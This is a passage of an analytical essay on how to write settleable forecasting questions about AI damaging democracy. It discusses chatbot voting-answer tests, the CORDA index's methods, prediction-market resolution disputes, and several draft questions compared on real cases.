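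The AI products tested also did worse in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. In Gardner's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If voters relied on these products, this gap would harm political equality, which the LDI does not measure directly.

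The number of voters who received bad advice has to be estimated separately. In the Pew survey mentioned earlier, 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were potentially misleading, about 0.5% of adults would have received such an answer. The true share is probably lower, because many people ask only about candidates. Some of those who received a misleading answer would also have checked it or already known the rule. To count the votes lost because of AI, researchers would also need to know how often the same people would have been misled without it, for example by an old leaflet or a neighbour.

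Chatbots sometimes repeat errors that other sources also make. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented its survey data. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026), the figures had reached AI answers about 15 midterm races, but *The New York Times* and other poll aggregators had picked them up too.

Test results also go out of date quickly. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI planned for ChatGPT to show voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works starting in the autumn, after de la Fuente and colleagues had finished collecting answers. Answers can also vary between users, which a test that starts from a blank account misses. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, quotes researchers who thought it was too early to conclude firmly whether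 chatbots are systematically biased or inaccurate.

However, the models rarely endorsed false claims about elections. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics such as voting by non-citizens, no model affirmed the false claim more than 4% of the time. This is evidence against the expectation that chatbots will spread stories of stolen elections, at least in answers to single questions. Results might differ in longer conversations.

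### Scoring countries' vulnerability

A model test covers one product and doesn't measure conditions in the country where people use it. The same forged recording might cause a scandal in one country and end press freedom in another. CORDA, a pilot index from August 2026, is meant to capture that difference. It scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to democratic backsliding amplified by AI.

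CORDA has five "drivers":

- economic inequality, including the risk that governments depend less on taxing workers
- the information environment, including synthetic content and targeted propaganda
- elite defection, meaning that powerful groups abandon or fight over the existing order
- state capacity, where AI develops faster than governments can regulate it
- polarization

The drivers draw on 117 indicators, of which only 29 are specific to AI. The other 88 describe the health of a country's democracy. Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and a higher score means less vulnerability. The top ten are all liberal democracies.

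That ranking is partly built into CORDA, which includes democracy indicators so that an authoritarian state scores worse than a democracy at the same level of AI capability. The rationale is that AI does political damage at lower levels of capability where power is already concentrated. The high scores of liberal democracies are therefore not evidence that democracy protects a country from AI. If V-Dem later recorded a decline in a low-scoring country, the two measures might agree only because they reflect the same weak institutions.

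The method of averaging also matters. CORDA uses the arithmetic mean of its five drivers, so a strong driver can make up for a weak one. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, would penalize a country for uneven scores. Two invented countries show the difference.

| | Driver scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90, 90, 90, 90, 40 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
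| Country B | 78, 78, 78, 78, 78 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

A ranks above B under the first method and below it under the second. In the real index, New Zealand ranks 10th of 27 with the arithmetic mean and 19th with the geometric mean, because its polarization score is weak compared with its others. The change of method alone moves it from the top of the middle third to the top of the bottom third. CORDA's ranking was almost always stable under the other changes tested, such as different weights and ways of filling gaps in the data.

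A good argument for the geometric mean is that someone who wants to damage a democracy will attack its weakest point, and low inequality may not help much if half the country refuses to believe the other half. But the geometric mean would move New Zealand nine places because of polarization, which is CORDA's least reliable driver. Its indicators agree with each other much less than those of the other drivers do. V-Dem faced a similar choice with its electoral index and gave each approach half the weight.

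CORDA would have trouble registering damage that happened everywhere. Its creators put the indicators on a common scale with min-max normalization:

scaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the scoring uses the lowest and highest values among the 27 countries, a country's score depends on how it compares with the others. If AI weakened the information environment by the same amount in all 27, the differences between them would stay the same and no score would change. A country could even look safer because the worst one had become worse.

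The pilot also leaves out some ways AI could harm a democracy, such as its use inside the executive branch, where software could replace officials who might have refused an order. It treats AI as a tool in human hands and gives no credit for ways AI might help, such as fact-checking. CORDA acknowledges all of this. It is also meant to score exposure before harm occurs, so a low score in 2030 would not mean that AI had harmed the country. With data from only one edition, nobody can yet check whether low-scoring countries go on to decline.

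### From capability to harm

A model's abilities can damage a democracy only if somebody uses the model for politics, the result reaches many people, it changes what they believe or do, and that change weakens an institution. The table gives an invented probability for each step in one national election, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Evidence that bears on it |
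|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: a model can produce convincing fakes or arguments | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Model evaluations |
| Use: somebody uses it to deceive voters | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Reports of covert operations |
| Reach: the material reaches a large share of voters | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Platform data |
| Effect on people: it changes the result, or many reject the result | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Field experiments, polls |
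| Effect on institutions: a check on power is weaker at the end of 2030 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Rulings, laws, democracy indices |
| All five | 0.02% | 0.7% | 9% | |

None of the ranges looks absurdly wide, but the highest product is 400 times the lowest. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because a forecaster is unlikely to be too low on every step. If the errors on the five steps are unrelated, a fair range for the product spans a factor of about 24.

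The range matters more because the running question does not name a country. If democracies hold 100 such elections before the deadline and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one case is about 2% with the low figures, 49% with the middle ones and over 99% with the high ones. Someone could defend almost any forecast this way. In reality the outcomes would not be independent, because campaigns copy each other and the same platforms operate in many countries.

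The table also shows why better model evaluations would help little. If a perfect test proved that the ability exists, the middle estimate would rise only from 0.67% to 0.70%, because few people doubted that it did. Learning that deceptive AI-made material had reached a large share of voters would settle the first three steps and raise the estimate to 5%. A test showing that the ability was missing would be more informative because it would reduce the estimate to zero, but only for that model and that kind of harm. A weak model can still do harm by giving wrong answers, as the voting tests illustrate.

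*Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) requires a causal claim in this area to have a specified intervention, an outcome, a comparison, and assumptions that justify reading the difference as an effect. Google DeepMind's experiment meets these requirements for its participants' opinions, because they were randomly assigned to talk to the AI or not, but it can't meet them for a country's courts or elections. CORDA has no intervention or comparison, though it could help a forecaster choose a figure for the last step, since a deceived electorate is more dangerous where institutions are already weak.

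In the invented republic, Ines and Tomas would have learned from a 2026 test of voice cloning that somebody could forge the recordings, which both of them probably assumed already. They might have learned from a vulnerability score that the country's institutions were fragile. But the fact that best explained the licensing of the press was that the president had already tried it twice, which a forecaster could have learned from old newspapers.

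## What should a question say so that it can be settled?

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise authors to put their questions through a clairvoyance test, which Metaculus names after the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Authors imagine handing the question to a clairvoyant and check whether that person could give a definite answer. A clairvoyant who had watched every day of the invented republic's history would know about the recordings, the ruling and the licences, but still couldn't tell Ines and Tomas whether AI had caused "large-scale damage to democratic norms".

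When a question fails the test, Metaculus recommends replacing it with several specific ones. For example, to find out whether the United States is declining as a world power, it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP.

### Ten rules to write down first

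The table lists the rules that a question about damage to democracy needs, with a sample sentence for each. Most of the samples come from a question about V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI).

| Part | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A country counts if its LDI is lower for 2030 than for 2025. |
| Countries | The question covers the 87 countries that V-Dem's March 2026 report classes as democracies. |
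| Size of change | The fall must be at least 0.10, and the countries that qualify must together have at least 5% of the world's population. |
| Source and vintage | Both scores come from V-Dem's March 2031 release, including any corrections by 30 June 2031. |
| Waiting period | Forecasting closes on 31 December 2030, and nobody settles the question before 30 June 2031. |
| Substitute | If V-Dem has no 2030 scores by then, its 2029 scores decide. If its formula has changed, the judges apply the 2026 formula to the new component scores. |
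| Disagreement between indices | A country does not count if its EIU score rose over the same years. |
| AI's role | AI counts only if a published official finding states what the software did. |
| Judges | The platform's administrators decide, and nobody who has forecast or bet on the question takes part. |
| Annulment | The administrators annul the question if V-Dem publishes no scores for 2029 or 2030. A surprising result is no reason to annul. |

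The 5% rule defines "large-scale". The United States is the most populous country that V-Dem counts as a democracy, and it has about 4% of the world's people, so decline in a single country cannot produce a yes. The threshold is not very hard to meet, though. On V-Dem's figures alone, the five years to 2025 would have met it, because the United States, Argentina, Peru and Slovakia each lost at least 0.17 and together have slightly more than 5% of the world's people.

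If V-Dem closed, an older V-Dem score would be a safer substitute than International IDEA's or the EIU's index. International IDEA's scores are free and come with uncertainty estimates, but its *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) explains that it collects its indicators from datasets that others compile, so it would lose much of its material without V-Dem. The EIU's index is independent, but its scores can't simply be converted to V-Dem's, since the two indices recorded declines of very different sizes for the United States in 2025.

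The question writer also has to state that the question is about V-Dem's figure. Metaculus assumes by default that a question is about the "true answer" and that the named source is only a way of finding it. Without that statement, a forecaster who thinks V-Dem's experts have grown gloomier could argue that the true fall was smaller than 0.10.

One existing question lacks some of these parts. Traders on Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States* gave an 18% chance that the EIU would rate the country a hybrid or authoritarian regime "before 2030". The criteria count only reports published before 1 January 2030, and on the current timetable the last of those will describe 2028, so events in 2029 can't affect the answer. The American score would have to fall by 1.65 points in three years, an average of 0.55 a year, compared with a fall of 0.20 in 2025.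 The criteria also don't cover what happens if the EIU moves its cut-offs or stops publishing.

### Disputes over real money

Polymarket bettors have fought over several of the same omissions. One bet asked whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. According to Omelchenko, in *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, the answer depended on a "consensus of credible reporting", and several major news outlets described his outfit at a NATO event that June as a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the bet still settled as no, as an earlier bet on a similar outfit had. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a disagreement among traders about whether Polymarket's American platform was "live" once a small group of testers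 could use it. A question about whether a government "uses" AI would raise the same problem when the first pilot project began.

The choice of judge matters as much as the definitions. When traders challenge a result on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* describes a $7 million bet on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed minerals deal. The two sides had not reached an agreement, but one large holder cast enough votes to keep the answer at yes.

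Even a respected source can be wrong for a few hours. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine that Polymarket uses to settle bets. ISW (2025) disclosed that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the map on the night of 15 November and that staff had removed it before the next day's work began. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that bettors that night stood to gain as much as 33,000% if Russia took the town of Myrnohrad, and that the institute removed an employee. The rules of a related bet, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30?*, named a second map in case ISW's was unavailable, which does not help if ISW's map is available but wrong. The rules also disregarded any later loss of the town. Reading a source some weeks after publication,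 as the sample sentence on vintage requires, gives its owners time to notice a false entry.

In March 2026, the war correspondent Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside a Jerusalem suburb. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile did not count. Fabian's *86 minutes left. You are the only one responsible for your life* (The Times of Israel, 2026) describes how people who had bet against a strike demanded that he change his report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the messages threatened his life and his family. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, which would help protect them if people bet large sums on its scores.

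### An index decline, with no claim about cause

The first draft needs little more than a headline and the sentences in the table, except the one on AI's role.

> Will the LDI fall by at least 0.10 between 2025 and 2030 in democracies that together have at least 5% of the world's population?

A yes would show that democracy had declined on a large scale, but coups, wars or ambitious presidents could cause that without any help from AI. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when its wording diverges from its intended meaning, and accepts a proxy if it carries substantial information about what people care about. This draft question carries plenty of information about democracy but hardly any about AI.

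This question would miss harm from AI that does not change the LDI, such as persuasion in private conversations, and harm in countries that are already autocracies. It would also miss damage late in 2030, because V-Dem averages each score over the year. A government could therefore avoid a yes by waiting until November 2030 to attack its courts. V-Dem's experts would know part of the answer in advance, so the rules should bar them from betting.

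### An event with an official finding about AI

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will at least one of three events happen in any of the 87 countries, and will a court, national election authority or official inquiry find that AI contributed to it? The events are that a court or election authority cancels a national election, that a government closes news outlets or makes them apply for licences, and that the authorities detain or deport at least 50 people for peaceful protest or political speech. The finding must appear in a published document, state what the software did, and be the body's own conclusion, not an allegation that the document repeats. AI means software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, or that picks out people from data, but not systems that only rank posts in a feed. Anyone may submit a document until 30 June 2031, and the answer is no if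 none qualifies.

The last paragraph addresses a problem Metaculus had with the GEO Group contract, which forecasters missed even though it already met the criteria. A missed document could still lead to a wrong resolution of "no", but nobody would have to prove that no such document existed anywhere in 87 countries.

The draft partly conflicts with Metaculus's advice against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words. Metaculus's example of a poor question is whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Officials under pressure choose vague wording, and forecasters then argue about what they meant. Metaculus makes an exception for formal, well-defined terms. A court's stated grounds for a ruling come close to meeting that standard, but the report of a political inquiry may not.

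The draft question would wrongly resolve yes if a government cancelled an election it was losing and a friendly court blamed deepfakes that never existed. It would also count cases where a human impersonator could easily have replaced the AI. It would miss most repression in countries whose courts and inquiries do not investigate the police. Lai and colleagues suggest that courts ask the parties in a case whether and how they used generative AI. Election authorities could ask campaigns the same thing, which would create some of the records the draft relies on.

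Gaming is a serious problem here because someone with a large bet on yes could easily forge a recording. Metaculus tells question writers to avoid questions that would reward illegal or harmful interference if the stakes were high enough, with exceptions for topics of clear public interest. This draft is suitable for forecasters who earn a score, but not for a market with millions of dollars in it.

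### A pair of forecasts that depend on AI progress

Will the first draft settle as yes if at least half of LEAP's panellists choose "rapid" in December 2030 as the best description of AI progress? Will it settle as yes if fewer than half do?

A published version would repeat the first draft's criteria in full, because Metaculus advises against linking one question to another. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, already plans to vote on whether progress was slow, moderate or rapid. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objects that panellists can't answer "none of these", and that even the slow scenario has AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, replied that the phrase "best matching" also covers progress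 slower than the slow scenario. The dispute matters less for this pair, which puts the slow and moderate scenarios on the same side.

Asking also for the chance of a rapid verdict allows a check on each forecaster:

overall forecast = chance of rapid × forecast if rapid + chance of not rapid × forecast if not rapid

Suppose a forecaster gives a rapid verdict a 30% chance. They give the first draft a 40% chance of yes if there is such a verdict and a 30% chance if there isn't. Their overall forecast should then be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 30%, or 33%. If they say 50%, their answers are inconsistent, and the organisers can ask them to review those answers before the forecasts count.

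*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios of the same kind. Assuming rapid progress, experts expected the share of Americans in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with only about half of the fall attributable to AI. Someone who saw only the 55% might blame AI for the whole fall. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they expected different speeds of progress. If that is true of democracy too, a vote on the speed of progress will leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

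Bright Line Watch has asked for forecasts conditional on something much easier to settle, the winner of the 2028 presidential election. In July 2026 its experts expected to rate American democracy in 2032 at 49 out of 100 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins, 67 if another Republican wins, and 72 if a Democrat does. Because these ratings differ by up to 23 points, an American version of the pair should ask for both forecasts under each kind of winner. Otherwise, if a forecaster links rapid AI progress with one party's victory, their forecasts would mix the effects of the two.

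Even then, the gap between the forecasts measures the effect of faster AI, not of AI as a whole. If today's systems were already doing great damage, both forecasts would be high and the gap could be close to zero. Forecasters can also be careless with little risk to their scores. Someone who thinks a rapid verdict has a 10% chance can give an extreme "rapid" forecast to attract attention, expecting the organisers to score it only one time in ten.

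### A panel that judges AI's contribution

> Fifteen panellists rate how much AI contributed to each event on the second draft's list and to each national decline that passes the first draft's tests. The answer is yes if at least ten rate any case 3 or 4. It is no if at least ten rate every case 2 or less, or if there are no cases. Otherwise the administrators annul the question.

| Rating | Meaning |
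|---|---|
| 0 | No reliable record shows that anyone used AI |
| 1 | Somebody used AI, but the damage would have been much the same without it |
| 2 | AI made the damage faster or deeper, but damage of this kind would have happened by the deadline anyway |
| 3 | Without AI, the damage would probably not have happened by the deadline |
| 4 | Without AI, the damage would almost certainly not have happened by the deadline |

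The definition of AI is the same as in the second draft. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between writing detailed rules in advance and stating principles with a procedure for deciding the details later. The index question fixes nearly all of its details in advance, while a panel leaves the hardest part to be decided in 2031, so the panel's procedure needs as much care as the question's wording.

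Selection of the judges could start in 2027, before anyone knows which cases will arise. An academic association would publish a pool of about 60 specialists in comparative politics, digital forensics and election law, then draw 15 of them by lot in 2031, so that bettors and governments would not know in advance whom to lobby. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) recommends a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts alongside an advisory council of 40 member states. Such a council would be a mistake here, because its members might include governments being judged.

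The panel should exclude anyone who has forecast or bet on the question, works for one of the governments concerned, or receives money from an AI company. The organisers would pay every panellist the same fee whatever the verdict, and keep their names secret until everyone had voted.

Each panellist would write down a rating and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's, then read the others' reasons and revise once. The organisers would publish both versions. The reasons should name the document behind each step, because ten people can easily rely on the same mistake. For example, the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the Romanian court as noting that the election was distorted through the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. In the ruling, that is an allegation from the intelligence notes. If ten panellists relied on this summary, anyone reading the published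 reasons could find out.

The required level of agreement determines how much the result depends on luck. Suppose 55% of all eligible specialists would rate a case 3 or 4, and the organisers draw the panel at random.

| Rule for a panel of 15 | Yes | No | Annulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 votes | 65% | 35% | Never |
| At least 10 votes | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Under the eight-vote rule, the draw could easily reverse the answer. The ten-vote rule usually produces no answer, a reasonable result when the field is split almost evenly. If 80% of specialists favored yes, the panel would reach ten yes votes 94% of the time. Near-even splits are common in this field. When Bright Line Watch asked political scientists in July 2026 to describe the current American system, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose tilted elections with weak checks. Specialists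 in AI differ widely too. In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation in their answers, and each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

Settling a question by later judgement is called intersubjective resolution. Murphy defended LEAP's use of it by citing Witkowski and others (2017) and Karger and others (2021), and said that such methods rely on the wisdom of crowds. Judges' mistakes tend to cancel out when they differ, but not when most judges make the same one. Political scientists have shared a mistake before, when they overestimated the chance of events that would harm American democracy. Murphy also acknowledged that some people at the Forecasting Research Institute find questions settled this way much less convincing than ordinary ones.

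A panel alarmed about AI in general could produce a false yes, and the draft question would miss harm whose records are still secret in 2031. Metaculus would probably not host the question without a special reason, because its guidelines rule out most questions that need more than about fifteen minutes of an administrator's time.

### The drafts on three real cases

The table applies each draft to one country for one year, as if written that January with a deadline of 31 December. It leaves out the 5% rule, which no single country can meet.

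| Draft | United States, 2025 | Slovakia, 2023 | Romania, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index decline | Yes | No | Almost certainly no |
| Event with an official finding | Unclear | No | No, though later summaries suggest yes |
| Conditional pair | Yes if progress is not rapid; "rapid" forecast annulled | No if progress is not rapid; "rapid" forecast annulled | Almost certainly no if progress is not rapid; "rapid" forecast annulled |
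| Panel | Probably no | No | Probably no; unclear if feeds count as AI |

The American LDI fell by 0.18, and the EIU's score also fell, so the index draft settles as yes. If the disagreement rule had required a fall of a tenth of the scale on both indices, the question would have settled as no despite the largest one-year decline in American history. The official-finding draft is unclear because journalists reported that the State Department used AI to find foreign students to expel. Whoever settles it would have to check whether the authorities detained or deported at least 50 people on those grounds, and whether any court made its own finding about the software. The panel would have plenty to read about the American case, but in the known records AI was a tool of a policy that didn't depend on it.

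The index draft settles as no for Slovakia because the election was on 30 September and the new government could affect only the last quarter of the yearly average. It would have had to cut the score by 0.40 at once to lower the 2023 figure by 0.10. No event on the list happened either, so the panel has no case to judge. With a five-year window, the index draft would settle as yes, because Slovakia had lost at least 0.17 by 2025. The panel would then have to decide whether a fake recording two days before the vote had brought that government to power, and it seems unlikely that ten members would vote the same way.

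The Romanian court cancelled the election on 6 December 2024, so the cancellation could affect only the last 26 days, or about 7%, of the year. To lower the yearly average by 0.10 on its own, it would have had to cut the LDI by 1.4 for those days, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The official-finding draft settles as no because the judges repeated an allegation about AI but made no finding. Without the clause requiring a finding, the answer would depend on whether the administrators read the ruling or a later summary of it.

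None of the drafts gives a clear yes that also implicates AI. That may be the right answer for all three cases, but drafts this strict could also miss real harm. The invented republic is a useful check, because its court did cancel an election over AI-made recordings. The official-finding draft settles as yes when that ruling appears, and Ines wins. If the panel decided instead, Tomas would have a good chance, because the president had already tried twice to license the press.

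### Why ask all of them

The index draft, the official-finding draft and the panel together distinguish situations that would look the same under any one of them. The conditional pair reuses the index draft's answer, so the table leaves it out.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Index yes, official finding no, panel no | Democracies declined for other reasons, or AI's part left no record |
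| Index no, official finding yes | AI did local harm that did not spread, or the index has not registered it yet |
| Index yes, official finding yes, panel no | AI played a part in a decline that would have happened anyway |
| All three yes | AI probably caused serious damage during a large decline |

*Conditional Trees* measures how much the answer to a question would tell a forecaster. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts on AI risk to build linked sets of questions, choosing the ones whose answers would tell them most. The same arithmetic can be applied here with invented figures. Suppose Tomas thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is doing large-scale damage. He expects the index draft to settle as yes 70% of the time if it is and 50% if it isn't, so a yes raises his estimate only to 13%. He expects an official finding 60% of the time if AI is doing such damage and 20%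 if it isn't. If the two answers are otherwise independent, a yes on both raises his estimate to 32%. In practice they overlap, since a cancelled election can also lower a country's LDI, so his estimate would be a little lower.

A few questions still can't show who forecasts well. If a type of event happens 70% of the time, it takes about 320 questions about such events for a forecaster who always says 70% to score reliably better than one who always says 60%. The set is therefore mainly useful as a record of what happened.

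All four drafts look only for harm, so the best result they can return is that AI did no damage. That bias is common. When Bright Line Watch reviewed 82 events that experts had forecast, it counted 73 as unambiguously bad for democracy. A fifth question should be able to record a gain:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will a national or state election authority publish a randomised trial, run during a real election, in which voters offered an AI tool were at least two percentage points more likely to vote than voters not offered it?

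A trial is a stricter standard than a court's finding, so requiring one for benefits would tilt the comparison towards harm. The panel could correct for this by also rating the largest rises in the LDI on the same five-step scale, with "improvement" in place of "damage". A country whose fact-checking software had kept an election honest could then score a 3, as the republic could for its recordings.

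The set would show gains and losses side by side, but someone has to decide in advance whether gains cancel losses. The running question is about damage, and the simplest rule takes that word literally: "Gains in one country do not offset a loss in another." Tomas might have refused to sign that rule in 2026, but it would have been better to learn of his objection then.
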